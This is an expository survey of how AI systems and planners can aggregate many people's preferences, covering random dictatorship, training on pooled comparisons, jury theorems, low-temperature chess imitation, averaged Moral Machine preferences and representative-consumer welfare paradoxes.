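A bound that grows with m is a concern for language models, which choose among an astronomical number of possible replies, but the construction behind it needs about as many opposed groups as there are options. Suppose there are only g groups of equal size, and the members of each group have the same utilities and choose consistently. Then each group's favourite is drawn with probability at least 1/g. If no utility is negative, the lottery's expected total utility is at least 1/g of the best possible total, however many options there are.

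### Intense minorities

Wojtowicz and colleagues study a system that answers many questions, each with two possible answers. Their main assumption is that each person's utility is linear in a fixed list of features. In decisions about who should receive a kidney, the features include the years of life a patient would gain and the years the patient has waited. A person's utility for giving the kidney to a patient is then

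u = θ₁ × (first feature) + θ₂ × (second feature) + …

where the coefficients θ say how much the person cares about each feature. The assumption is less restrictive than it looks, because the list can include squares and products of the original features.

Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare relative to tossing a coin on every question. For each question, they subtract one half from the probability that the system gives the first answer, then multiply the result by the person's utility for the first answer minus their utility for the second. The average over all questions is that person's welfare. Because utilities are linear, a system affects everyone's welfare only through how much more of each feature it delivers than coin tosses would. They call this short list of numbers, one per feature, the system's impact.

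Measured this way, the worst-case loss of random dictatorship has no upper bound. Suppose ten people face a yes-or-no question. Ann gains 10 points from a yes, and the other nine lose 1 point each. Yes is better by 1 point in total, but a frequency matcher picks it only one time in ten. Compared with a coin toss, always picking yes gains 0.5 points on average, while the frequency matcher loses 0.4.

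The general proof uses the same kind of conflict, in which one person or small group has a strong preference and a large majority has a weak preference the other way. The proof sets the strengths so that the two sides cancel in the weighted sum, then adds a tiny preference that everybody shares. The best policy serves this shared preference, which is all that remains of the sum. But each person, as dictator, would act almost entirely on their side of the conflict, so a lottery over dictators delivers almost none of what everybody wants. The smaller the shared preference, the smaller the fraction of the best possible welfare that the lottery achieves. The proof works for any fixed chances of drawing each person, provided that more than one person has weight in the welfare sum and that policies can vary in at least two independent directions.

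This seems to contradict the guarantee that Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey mention, under which a lottery that gives every group some weight always achieves a fixed fraction of the best possible welfare. The difference can come from the choice of zero point. If we measure Ann's household from each person's worse answer instead of from a coin toss, a yes is worth 10 points in total, a no is worth 9, and the lottery is worth 9.1, or 91 per cent of the best. The lottery falls short by 0.9 points on either scale, so a percentage loss means little unless the baseline is given.

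### Training on pooled comparisons

Wojtowicz and colleagues also examine the pooled comparisons that developers use to adjust language models. They prove that fitting the logistic model to these comparisons has the same effect on each person's expected welfare as a lottery that, for each question, draws one of the people who labelled it and gives the answer that person picks.

The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit, no small change to the coefficients makes the recorded choices more probable. For the logistic model, this implies that the features of the chosen answers have the same average under the fitted model as under the labellers' own choices. With linear utilities, welfare depends only on this average, so the model need not match the labellers' frequencies on each question, as long as the differences cancel across questions.

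The result holds only if the training questions are as varied as those the system later answers, and in the same proportions, and if the system gives each answer with its fitted probability. If a developer goes further and trains the system to maximise the fitted scores, the system behaves differently, in a way that depends on how fitted reward models combine people's preferences.

If labellers always pick the answer they prefer, and each person is equally likely to label any question, the lottery is an ordinary random dictatorship and nobody gains by lying. Gibbard's uniqueness result does not apply here, because linear utilities rule out many of the preferences that his theorem allows. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that under linear utilities other rules, including a majority vote on each question, are also strategy-proof and respect unanimous preferences.

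When labellers' choices vary, answering honestly is no longer their best strategy. A labeller with a mild preference might pick the preferred answer 60 per cent of the time, but could gain influence by picking it every time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that under the logistic model, a labeller always benefits from acting as if their preferences were stronger than they are, and that however much they already exaggerate, they would benefit from exaggerating more.

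If a developer kept a record of who gave each label, it could give some people's labels more weight on some questions, and the same training procedure could then recover the weighted sum of everyone's preferences. Without that record, the result depends only on the share of labels each answer received.

### Losses measured on real choices

Wojtowicz and colleagues then estimated the loss on four sets of human choices. In the kidney data, people each made about 400 choices between two patients. In the food data, 19 people involved in a charity that distributes surplus food each made 45 choices about which recipient should get a donation. In the trolley problem data, visitors to the Moral Machine website chose which of two groups an autonomous car should spare. In the language model data, 2,387 people compared chatbot replies. The researchers fitted coefficients to each person's own choices,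 then calculated what fraction of the best possible gain over coin tosses a random dictatorship would lose.

| Choices | Average majority margin | Loss under random dictatorship | Held-out choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 0.66 | 15.7% | 87.8% |
| Language model replies | 0.60 | 26.0% | 74.5% |
| Food distribution | 0.52 | 31.0% | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 0.41 | 41.8% | 60.1% |

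The majority margin is the gap between the shares of people who favour each answer, so 0.66 corresponds to a typical split of 83 to 17. Losses fall steadily as the margin rises. The worst case arises when an intense minority faces a weakly opposed majority, a pattern that did not appear in these data. Wojtowicz and colleagues add that people in the kidney and food data mostly agree about which features are good and differ over how much each one matters. This agreement can't be the whole explanation, because the loss is larger in the food data than in the language model data, where people disagree far more about which features are good.

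If a share p of people favour the better answer to a question, a lottery achieves 2p − 1 of the possible gain over a coin toss, which is the margin in favour of that answer. The overall loss therefore depends on the average margin, with each question weighted by the total utility at stake. For kidneys, a loss of 15.7 per cent means that this weighted margin is about 0.84, well above the unweighted 0.66. The weighted margin is higher because people agreed more on the questions that mattered more, which reduced the loss.

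The percentages are rough estimates, partly because the calculation treats the fitted coefficients as utilities on a common scale, so a person who chooses more consistently counts as having stronger preferences. The trolley estimate is the weakest. In a test on 200 participants, the fitted model correctly predicted only 60 per cent of held-out choices, and its probabilities were less accurate than a constant guess of 50 per cent. Some of the disagreement about trolley problems may therefore be noise. Assuming that utilities are linear seems to introduce less error. Adding squared features clearly improved the fit only for kidneys. If people's true utilities included these features, a planner who maximised the sum of utilities using the linear estimates would lose between 0.9 and 4 per cent of the available welfare.

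A larger limitation is that every question had only two answers. With two answers, there cannot be a compromise that everyone ranks second, so the kind of loss seen in the town could not occur within any question. A chatbot that writes its own replies can look for compromises, so frequency matching might lose more value in that setting than these figures suggest.

### Floors under individual harm

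Averages also hide individual losses. In the language model data, some people were worse off than under coin tosses, whether the system maximised the sum of utilities, learned from pooled comparisons or acted as a random dictatorship. Wojtowicz and colleagues propose maximising the weighted sum while keeping everyone's welfare at or above a chosen floor. They prove that the solution also maximises a weighted sum in which people who would otherwise fall below their floor get extra weight and everyone else keeps their original weight.

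The designer has to choose the floors. A floor of zero means nobody does worse than under coin tosses. The designer could instead let each person lose at most 5 per cent of the most they could have gained. In the language model data, tighter floors protected the people at the bottom but lowered average welfare, and almost all of that drop was due to a small number of people whose floors took effect.

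One of their proposals is to set each person's floor at the welfare they would get from random dictatorship. That lottery itself meets the floors, so they are always achievable, and the solution has at least as high a sum of utilities as the lottery while leaving nobody worse off. In the town, the solution is to build the compromise if it is worth 9 to everyone. If it is worth only 5, a planner can do no better than frequency matching under these floors, because any gain for the pool's supporters would push the library's supporters below their floor. Applying the floors requires knowing each person's utilities, which a pooled record of choices does not contain.

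### Pretrained language models

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) remark in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that a pretrained language model, one that has only learned to predict text, resembles a random dictatorship. The voters are the people who wrote the training text, and each has influence in proportion to how much they wrote. The researchers do not test this observation.

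The comparison is partly right mathematically, because training to predict the next word aims to match frequencies. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it, so a perfect predictor would produce each complete text as often as it occurs in its training data. It would not blend its authors into a single average opinion or switch authors mid-sentence, because each new word depends on all the words before it.

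But each author's influence depends on the prompt. Phrasing a question like a post on an accountancy forum makes the continuations that accountants write more probable, and a million words about gardening by somebody else have little effect on the answer. The amount a person has written matters only relative to others who write in similar contexts. In Gibbard's theorem, the chances of drawing each person are fixed in advance, but here whoever words the question can influence them.

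Text is also a poor substitute for a ballot. People quote their opponents, write fiction and repeat what their employers want them to say, so a random draw from their writing may not show what they would choose. People who write nothing have no chance of being drawn, even if the system's answers affect them. Many operators also set their models to favour likely words more strongly than the training frequencies warrant, so the models give the most common answer more often than a lottery would.

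Further training can remove a model's resemblance to random dictatorship. Maura-Rivero and colleagues invented a population in which three people out of five liked blue best and two liked red best, then trained a small language model on 2,048 comparisons generated from it. A random dictatorship would have answered blue 60 per cent of the time and red 40 per cent. The standard method, which fits a score to the comparisons and trains the model to maximise it, produced a model that almost always answered red. This is consistent with the result about pooled comparisons, which concerns systems that answer with the fitted probabilities instead of maximising the score. The comparison with random dictatorship is therefore reasonable for an idealised pretrained model, but much weaker for the chatbots people use.

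### The case for the lottery

Random dictatorship gives each group influence in proportion to its size. If 45 per cent of residents want libraries, they get their way on 45 per cent of decisions, whereas under majority rule a permanent majority could outvote them every time. This agrees with Diamond's view that people with equal claims deserve an equal chance. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey note that group members could also take turns as dictator, so that everyone eventually gets to choose. Wojtowicz and colleagues add some empirical support. In all four of their datasets, when people chose consistently, welfare varied less from person to person under random dictatorship than under the alternatives they tested.

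Taking turns still loses the benefits of compromise, since both groups in the town would rather have the combined building every time than alternate. Proportional influence is most attractive when no good compromise exists or nobody can identify one.

It also has a practical drawback, because losers have to trust the draw. In 2012, German prosecutors investigated transplant centres where doctors had falsified records to move their patients up the waiting list, and organ donations fell by around 30 per cent the following year. When Walsh later helped update an organ-matching system that covered several countries, its rules could not involve randomness, because auditors had to be able to check them. Walsh suggests letting voters supply the randomness. Each of the n voters submits their favourite option and a whole number from 0 to n − 1. The numbers are added up and divided by n, and the remainder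 determines whose favourite wins. If at least two voters pick their numbers at random, the draw is fair and nobody can gain by changing their own number. But the scheme is no longer strictly strategy-proof, because a voter who knew all the other numbers could choose one that made their own favourite win.

Much of Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey's case for the lottery rests on another advantage, that it doesn't require comparing how strongly different people feel. They call the lottery weighted utilitarianism because it takes a weighted average of people's choices instead of their utilities.

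A price change illustrates the difference between matching how often people choose each option and adding up what the options are worth to them. Suppose a policy would change prices, and the government would charge every household the same fee in return. At some fee, half of the households would accept the change and half would refuse, so a frequency matcher would be equally likely to accept or refuse. This fee is the median of what the change is worth to households. A planner who adds up the value in money would instead compare the fee with the mean, which a few households with a lot at stake can pull far from the median.

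Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey apply both measures to the limits on Japanese car exports to the United States in the 1980s. Among households likely to buy a car, removing the limits would have been worth $319 on average, but the median was zero to the nearest dollar. The median reflects that most households hardly noticed the limits, but not how much the others lost. The lottery also leaves out intensity, since Ann's 10 points have no more influence than a housemate's 1.

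## Copying the most common or the mean choice

A system that matches how often people make each choice also reproduces their unpopular choices. A system can instead always give a single answer, either the most common choice or, where choices are numbers, their mean. This works very well when people share a goal and make unrelated mistakes, because the right answers outnumber the wrong ones. When people want different things, the same procedure overrides the minority's values.

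### The jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet asked how a jury's reliability depends on its size. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives his theorem in its modern form. An odd number of people, n, vote between two options, one of which is correct. There are two assumptions:

1. Competence: each person has the same probability p of voting correctly, and p is greater than 1/2.
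2. Independence: learning that some people voted correctly tells us nothing about whether the others did.

The probability that the majority is correct then rises with n and approaches 1.

Suppose three drivers want the faster of two roads, and each independently picks it 60 per cent of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time. With 101 drivers, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. On average 60.6 of them pick the faster road, with a standard deviation of 4.9, and the majority is wrong only when 50 or fewer do, which is about two standard deviations below the average. A frequency matcher trained on the same drivers picks the faster road 60 per cent of the time, however many drivers there are.

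If each driver is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority of 101 is right about 2 per cent of the time, and the frequency matcher does better, at 40 per cent. Tilley (2014), in *N Angry Men*, proves that majority rule is more likely to be right than random dictatorship if every voter's probability of being right is at least 1/2 and less than 1, and at least one voter's is above 1/2. The voters don't have to be equally skilled.

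The majority can still do worse than the best voter. If one driver is right 90 per cent of the time and two others 60 per cent, the majority is right 79 per cent of the time. That beats the average driver, at 70 per cent, but anyone who knew which driver was best would do better to copy that one.

With more than two options, the most common choice can be reliable even if each person is right less than half the time. Christian List and Robert Goodin proved in 2001 that the most common choice in a large enough group is almost certain to be right if people choose independently and each is more likely to pick the right option than any particular wrong one. For example, if each person has a 40 per cent chance of picking the right road and a 30 per cent chance of picking each of two wrong roads, the most common choice among 1,001 people is right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

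### Mistakes with a common cause

The weak point is the assumption that voters are independent. Voters often rely on the same witnesses, newspapers or habits of thought, so anything that misleads one of them is likely to mislead the rest, even if a secret ballot keeps them from influencing one another.

Suppose traffic reports are accurate on half of all days, and on those days 90 per cent of drivers find the faster road. On the other days the reports miss some roadworks, and only 40 per cent find it. Each driver is therefore right 65 per cent of the time. The majority of 101 drivers is almost always right when the reports are accurate, but right only 2 per cent of the time when they are not, so it is right 51 per cent of the time overall. A system that copies the most common choice is thus less reliable than a typical driver. Adding drivers makes the system less reliable still, because the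 majority becomes even more likely to be wrong when the reports are inaccurate.

A less severe bias limits the benefit of voting without reversing it. Suppose each driver has a 70 per cent chance of being right on four days out of five, and a 30 per cent chance on the fifth. A typical driver is then right 62 per cent of the time, and the majority of a large group about 80 per cent. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a general version of this result. They assume that votes are independent given the shared evidence, and that any probability of being right above 1/2 is at least as common as the one equally far below it (70 per cent at least as common as 30 per cent, for example). Majorities then become more reliable as groups grow, but their reliability approaches a limit, which is the probability that the shared evidence supports the right answer plus half the probability that it supports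 neither answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry favours this version, on the grounds that a theorem that makes huge crowds infallible casts doubt on its own assumptions.

The same limit applies to an imitator. More records of the same people reduce the noise in its estimate of what most people choose, but they cannot correct a mistake that most people make.

### Chess players and temperature

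Chess is a good test of this mechanism because the players share the goal of winning and a rating measures how well they achieve it. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) started with about a billion games from the website Lichess and trained separate models on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. Each model learned only to predict the next character in the written record of a game. It was not given the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

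A model like this gives each possible continuation a probability, and a setting called temperature controls how the system chooses among them. At temperature 1, the system uses the learned probabilities unchanged, which is frequency matching. At any other temperature T, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives three moves probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. At temperature 0.5 these become about 66, 24 and 11 per cent, and at 0.1 the top move has more than 99 per cent. In the limit of zero temperature, the system always picks the most common move.

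Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect imitator at temperature 1 cannot beat its best teacher if all the teachers supply equal shares of the data for every position. Its expected score is then the average of the teachers' scores, which cannot exceed the highest of them. Low temperatures remove this limit because they make the imitator favour the most common move. Suppose two players each find the good move 40 per cent of the time and otherwise always make the same blunder, but each has a different blunder. In the pooled record, the good move has a 40 per cent share and each blunder has 30 per cent, so the most common move is the good one even though both players usually get it wrong.

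The researchers estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three strength levels. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500, well above any player in their training data. They outperformed those players only at low temperatures. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform the players it was trained on at any temperature.

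To see where the improvement came from, the researchers took the model trained on the weakest players and compared its moves at the two temperatures in the same positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than 5 points in some positions. It also raised how often the model chose Stockfish's preferred move from 23 to 30 per cent. The larger gains in a few positions fit the idea that weak players lose through occasional blunders, which differ from player to player.

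Zhang and colleagues suspect that the effect vanished at 1500 because stronger players make more similar choices. They measured how varied the moves were in common positions, and the variety fell as the rating limit rose. They think a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player in the same way. This fits the jury theorem, since a vote cannot correct mistakes that most of the voters share. The explanation is still a hypothesis, because the measurements cover only three rating limits and leave out most middlegame positions, which are too rare to show any variety. The experiment is stronger evidence that outvoting errors works than of how far the method can go, and the researchers say it does not show that a model can find solutions that no human expert could.

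### Other ways to beat the teachers

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this outvoting of errors "skill denoising" and describe two other ways for an imitator to surpass its sources. They tested all three on invented facts about fictional people and places, so that a language model could not have learned the answers elsewhere. In the denoising test, 100 simulated experts each had a 20 per cent chance of knowing any given fact and otherwise believed a randomly chosen falsehood. On a typical fact, 20 experts agreed on the truth while the other 80 believed many different falsehoods. A small language model trained on their writing got more than 80 per cent of the facts right at temperature zero, but at temperature 1 it was about as accurate as a single expert.

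"Skill selection" depends on people writing mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer answers 90 per cent of legal questions correctly but only 30 per cent of questions about cryptography, and a cryptographer does the reverse. On an equal mix of questions, each is right 60 per cent of the time. If the lawyer writes 80 per cent of the legal answers and the cryptographer 80 per cent of the cryptographic ones, a model that gives each answer as often as it appears in the data is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78 per cent of the time. It can beat both experts without a low temperature because each expert wrote most of the answers in their own field.

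This advantage reverses when the people who write most about a subject know least about it. Cunningham (2023) observes in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* that a model that answers questions about water like a hydrologist will also answer questions about astrology like an astrologer.

"Skill generalization" means combining facts when no single person knows all of them. If one writer knows which city a person was born in and another knows which country that city is in, a model that has learned from both may name the person's country of birth. Voting and selection cannot do this, because nobody in the record has given the answer.

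These effects help explain why imitation isn't limited to human level, but the systems that far surpass experts have mostly trained on something besides imitation. The chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and rewarding moves that led to wins. The agent in *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also learns by trial and error, but it compares its own moves with what an expert did in similar situations. Chatbot developers also train on people's ratings of answers. Cunningham argues that these ratings draw on knowledge people can use when judging a text but not when writing one. He cites an experiment in which readers preferred summaries from a model trained on human ratings to human-written ones 70 per cent of the time, though he cautions that the human writers may have had different aims from the raters.

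### Teachers who almost agree

Unlike chess players, the members of most groups don't share exactly the same goal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers* (Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia, 2021) studies teachers whose goals differ slightly. It assumes an underlying reward that is a weighted sum of each outcome's features. Each teacher's weights equal the underlying weights plus random deviations, and each teacher acts perfectly by their own weights. A learner watches the teachers act and tries to do well by the underlying reward.

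The analysis starts with a random dictatorship, a lottery that picks one teacher to follow. Rewards are linear in the features, as in the study of pooled comparisons, so any policy that produces the same average amount of each feature has the same average reward as the lottery. Two standard learning algorithms find such a policy.

Noothigattu and colleagues then show that if the deviations follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ and there are d features, the lottery loses at most a constant times dσ compared with the best policy. Matching the teachers' average behaviour is therefore nearly optimal when the deviations are small. Adding teachers doesn't remove the remaining loss, because each new teacher also deviates slightly.

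If the deviations average out to zero, the underlying reward is also the average of the teachers' own rewards. The result then covers small differences in values as well as mistakes, so people with slightly different values lose little when a system imitates their average behaviour.

No algorithm can guarantee a better result from the teachers' behaviour alone. The proof constructs a problem with three actions in which exactly a third of the teachers choose each one, although one action is best by the underlying reward. Different underlying weights would make another action the best but leave the split the same, so a learner could not tell which action to take, even with infinitely many teachers.

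The most common choice can also be wrong in simple cases. Suppose there are two features, each with an underlying weight of 1, and three options.

| Option | First feature | Second feature | Underlying reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Mostly first | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Mostly second | −0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

A teacher with weights of 1.4 and 0.9 values the balanced option at 2.3 and the "mostly first" option at 2.35, so they pick "mostly first". In simulations of this kind with 500 teachers, when the deviations had a standard deviation of 1, as large as the weights themselves, the most common choice was one of the lopsided options. The balanced option corresponds to the town's combined building.

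Noothigattu and colleagues recovered the balanced option with a method that models the deviations and finds the underlying weights that best explain the observed split. It almost always succeeded, except when the lopsided options were nearly as good as the balanced one or the deviations were very large. But it assumes that the deviations follow a bell curve of known width and that the learner has access to every option's features. The researchers also note that in randomly generated problems, the best option is very likely to be the most common choice anyway.

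### When people want different things

Jury theorems assume that a correct answer exists before anyone votes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers disagree about whether questions of value have such answers, and it is often unclear what question a political vote is meant to answer. In a presidential election, for example, voters might be judging who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences.

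In the town, the pool's supporters are no more likely to be "right" than the library's, because each resident is correctly reporting what they would enjoy most. If we asked residents which building would most benefit the whole town, they would all be estimating the same fact. The jury theorem could then apply, and the most common answer might well be the combined building. But a record of what people choose for themselves doesn't contain those estimates.

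Lowering the temperature improves a chess model by suppressing blunders that a minority of players make, but it makes the outcome worse in the town by suppressing the library option. In Ann's household, her strong preference for a yes outweighs nine weak preferences for a no, yet lowering the temperature cuts the chance of a yes from one in ten to zero.

With two options, the most common choice has the highest aggregate value if the majority's share multiplied by its average strength of preference exceeds the same product for the minority. In a 55 to 45 split, the minority's option is better if its members care, on average, more than 1.22 times as much as the majority. In an 83 to 17 split, they would have to care nearly five times as much. Copying the most common choice is therefore quite safe when the majority is large and the stakes are similar for both sides, but unreliable when the vote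 is close.

### Averaging preferences about driverless cars

A system can estimate each person's values and act on the average of those values instead of copying choices. Researchers proposed this in 2018 for the choices that visitors made on the Moral Machine website. Their method fits a preference vector to each visitor's choices. The vector lists the weight the person gives to each feature of an accident, such as the number of deaths or whether the victims are pedestrians. The method then averages the vectors, and a self-driving car picks the outcome that scores higher under the average vector.

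Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analyse what happens to a minority under this method. They assume two groups, each with one preference vector shared by all its members. Every vector has length 1, and the difference between the two outcomes in a question is equally likely to point in any direction. The groups then disagree on a share of questions equal to the angle between their vectors divided by 180 degrees, so an angle of 90 degrees means they disagree on half of all questions.

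The share of disputes that the minority wins equals the angle between the average vector and the majority's vector, divided by the angle between the two groups' vectors. For a minority of 30 per cent, this formula gives the following results.

| Angle between the groups | Questions in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 29.6% |
| 90° | 50% | 25.8% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% |
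| 180° | 100% | 0% |

The minority always wins less than its 30 per cent share, and its share of wins falls as the disagreement grows. Random dictatorship would give it 30 per cent of the disputes in every row.

If we treat the vectors as utilities, averaging them and picking the option with the higher score is the same as picking the option with the higher total utility. The minority wins a dispute when its members care enough to make up for their smaller number. When the two groups have exactly opposite views, they care equally about every question, so the larger group always wins. If the vectors measure utility correctly, honest averaging therefore produces the aggregate optimum, and the minority's shortfall is a loss of proportional influence. But giving every vector a length of 1 assumes that everyone cares equally strongly overall.

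The result changes if people misstate their values. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always report a vector that makes the average equal to its own true vector, whatever the minority reports. If the minority is 30 per cent and the angle between the two groups' true vectors is 90 degrees, the majority turns its reported vector about 25 degrees from its true one, away from the minority's. This cancels the minority's effect on the direction of the average. The minority's best reply is to report its true vector, but it still wins none of the disputes, compared with 25.8 per cent when everybody is honest.

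This pair of reports is an equilibrium, meaning that neither group can do better by changing its own report alone. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute in any equilibrium. For a 30 per cent minority, an equilibrium exists when the angle is below about 155 degrees, but not above that. They argue informally that members of a group don't have to coordinate, as long as they know the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average.

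These results come from a simplified model and do not show that visitors to the Moral Machine behaved this way. Visitors chose between pairs of pictures and could not enter a vector directly, and real groups contain a range of views. The analysis does show that averaging preserves information about what people care about only if they report it honestly. If the median of each number in the vectors were used instead, no individual would gain by lying, but in the two-group model the majority would win every dispute even when everyone is honest.

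### The mean and the median

Where choices are themselves numbers, the best single number depends on how people's losses grow with distance from their ideal. Let the ideals be x₁, …, xₙ, with mean m, and let c be the number that the group adopts. Suppose first that each person loses the square of the distance between c and their ideal. Writing each distance as (xᵢ − m) + (m − c) and expanding the square gives

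Σ(xᵢ − c)² = Σ(xᵢ − m)² + n(m − c)²

The middle term of the expansion disappears because the deviations from the mean add up to zero. The first term on the right doesn't depend on c, and the second is zero only when c = m. The mean therefore gives the lowest total loss.

Now suppose each person's loss is the distance itself between c and their ideal. Increasing c slightly reduces the loss of everyone with a higher ideal and increases everyone else's loss by the same amount. The total loss therefore falls if more than half of the people have ideals above c, and decreasing c likewise helps if more than half have ideals below it. The total is lowest at the median, where no more than half of the people are on either side.

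Suppose three neighbours share a garden, and their ideal numbers of trees are 0, 0 and 9. The mean is 3 and the median is 0.

| Trees planted | Total squared distance | Total distance | Neighbours who get their ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 9 | 2 |
| 3 | 54 | 12 | 0 |
| 9 | 162 | 18 | 1 |

Planting three trees is best if each neighbour's loss is the square of the distance from their ideal number, because it spares the third neighbour a very large loss. It is worse than planting none if the loss is just the distance. It may please nobody if two neighbours want an open lawn for football and the third wants an orchard, since three trees spoil the lawn and don't make an orchard. If each neighbour cares only about getting their exact ideal number, the best number is the most common choice, which here is also 0.

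The formula for squared loss also explains why averaging works for estimates of a fact. If c is the true value, dividing the formula by n shows that the average squared error of individual guesses equals the squared error of the mean guess plus the variance of the guesses. The mean guess therefore never has a larger squared error than individual guesses have on average. If three people guess that a tree is 4, 6 and 11 metres tall and it is actually 8, their squared errors average 9.7, while the mean guess of 7 has a squared error of 1. But averaging removes only the variance, which measures how far the guesses differ from each other, so if everyone guesses 2 metres too low, the mean is also 2 metres too low.

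People also have more reason to exaggerate under the mean than under the median. In the garden, the neighbour who wants 9 trees can get them under the mean by asking for 27, if the other two still ask for 0. Under the median, the result is 0 trees whether that neighbour asks for 9 or 27.

Even when everyone is honest and losses are proportional to squared distance, the plain mean is best only if the same distance hurts everyone equally. Suppose the recorded choices are still 0, 0 and 9 trees, but the neighbour who wants 9 cares four times as much as each of the others. The lowest total loss is then at the weighted mean, (0 + 0 + 4 × 9) / 6 = 6 trees. If losses are instead proportional to distance, the best number changes from 0 to 9, because that neighbour now has more than half of the total weight.

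## Fitting one imagined person to everyone's choices

A system can infer preferences from people's choices instead of copying them. The simplest way is to find the one set of preferences that best explains all the choices, then do what an imagined person with those preferences, a "representative person", would want. Economists have used representative people since the nineteenth century to describe what a whole country buys, and developers of language models create one when they fit a single score to comparisons from thousands of people. A representative person can match the population's average behaviour perfectly and still prefer something that every real person would reject.

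### When a country shops like one person

To predict how a price change will affect a country's purchases, economists often treat the country as one consumer who spends everyone's combined income. This works for every distribution of income only if moving £100 from one household to another leaves total purchases unchanged, so every household, rich or poor, must divide its next pound between bread, rent and holidays in the same way. Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, trace this result to work that the economist W. M. Gorman published in 1953.

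A less demanding approach allows households to have different tastes, but fixes each household's share of total income and assumes that preferences are homothetic. This means that, at given prices, a household divides its spending between goods in the same proportions whether it is rich or poor. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, thinks few economists would find even these assumptions plausible.

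Without such assumptions, total demand may not match any consistent person's demand. For example, the group may buy basket x when it could have afforded y, and later buy y when it could have afforded x. Hugo Sonnenschein, Gérard Debreu and Rolf Mantel proved in the 1970s that almost any pattern of total demand can arise in an economy where each person is consistent. Kirman and a co-author proved in 1986 that this holds even when everyone has identical preferences and almost the same income.

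Even a representative who fits today's behaviour may stop fitting when policy changes. Kirman's example is a rule that limits how much investors can borrow to buy shares. The rule affects only some investors, so the representative who matched the market's total behaviour beforehand no longer matches it afterwards. An economist who used the old representative to predict the rule's effects would get them wrong.

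Jackson and Yariv describe a related problem with adding up utilities. Relative risk aversion measures how strongly someone dislikes a gamble over a given percentage of what they have. Suppose one person's risk aversion is always 0.2, another's is always 0.8, and they share a reward. The sum of their utilities has a risk aversion of 0.5 when the reward is worth 1, but only 0.24 when it is worth 100. So no one person with constant risk aversion can represent the pair. The same problem arises when people discount the future at different rates.

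### Preferring what everyone rejects

Kirman's most serious objection is that a representative consumer can prefer situation A to situation B when every real consumer prefers B to A, even if the representative predicts total purchases perfectly at all prices and incomes. A planner who followed the representative's preference would then violate the Pareto principle.

A change can raise the representative consumer's utility while making every actual consumer worse off. Michael Jerison gave the first numerical example in 1984. Dow and Werlang (1986) also showed this in *The consistency of welfare judgements with a representative consumer*. They proved that in economies where this cannot happen, some social welfare function (a rule that scores situations by people's utilities) ranks situations exactly as the representative consumer does.

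These early examples left it unclear whether the disagreement could be large. In the 1984 example, a payment of less than 0.5 per cent of total income would have made the representative agree with everyone else. Jerison (1997), in *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers*, notes that Dow and Werlang found a bigger gap, but only by letting people's incomes jump as prices changed. Kirman illustrated the problem with a diagram, but its representative matches total purchases in only two situations.

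Jerison therefore built a larger example without these weaknesses. Two consumers each receive half of total income and buy two goods. When the price of the first good doubles, each consumer needs 75 per cent more income to be as well off as before, but the representative consumer needs only 12 per cent more. If the government raised both incomes by 40 per cent when the price doubled, both real consumers would be worse off even though the representative would be better off.

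The gap arises because small errors accumulate. When a price rises by a penny, someone who buys ten units needs about ten pence more to stay as well off. An economist can therefore work out the compensation for a large rise by adding up purchases as the price rises. At a price of 1.5, one of Jerison's consumers needs 38.7 per cent more income and the other needs 37.5 per cent. The representative's compensation depends on average purchases, so it starts between the two and leaves one consumer slightly short.

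In Jerison's example, a consumer who falls even slightly below their original standard of living almost stops buying the first good. The representative's compensation depends on average purchases, so as these drop, the representative seems to need less for each further penny added to the price. Soon both consumers are well below their original standard of living and buy very little of the first good, yet the representative seems to need hardly any more compensation.

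### How large the disagreement usually is

The example depends on both consumers treating the second good as inferior, meaning that they buy less of it as their income rises. This is unusual because most goods are normal, meaning that people buy more of them as their income rises. Jerison shows that if all goods are normal and each person's share of total income is fixed, the disagreement must be small for the price changes that economists typically study. It must also be small if the representative has homothetic preferences, even when real consumers treat some goods as inferior.

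Suppose the representative spends half of total income on each of two goods at any prices, and the price of one good doubles. The old shopping basket now costs 1.5 times as much. If total income rises to slightly more than 1.5 times its old level, at least one real consumer can afford more than their old basket and must be better off, so consumers can't all need more than 1.5 times their old income to stay as well off. The representative needs √2, or about 1.41, times the old income. The real consumers' requirement can therefore exceed the representative's by at most about 6 per cent (1.5/1.41 ≈ 1.06).

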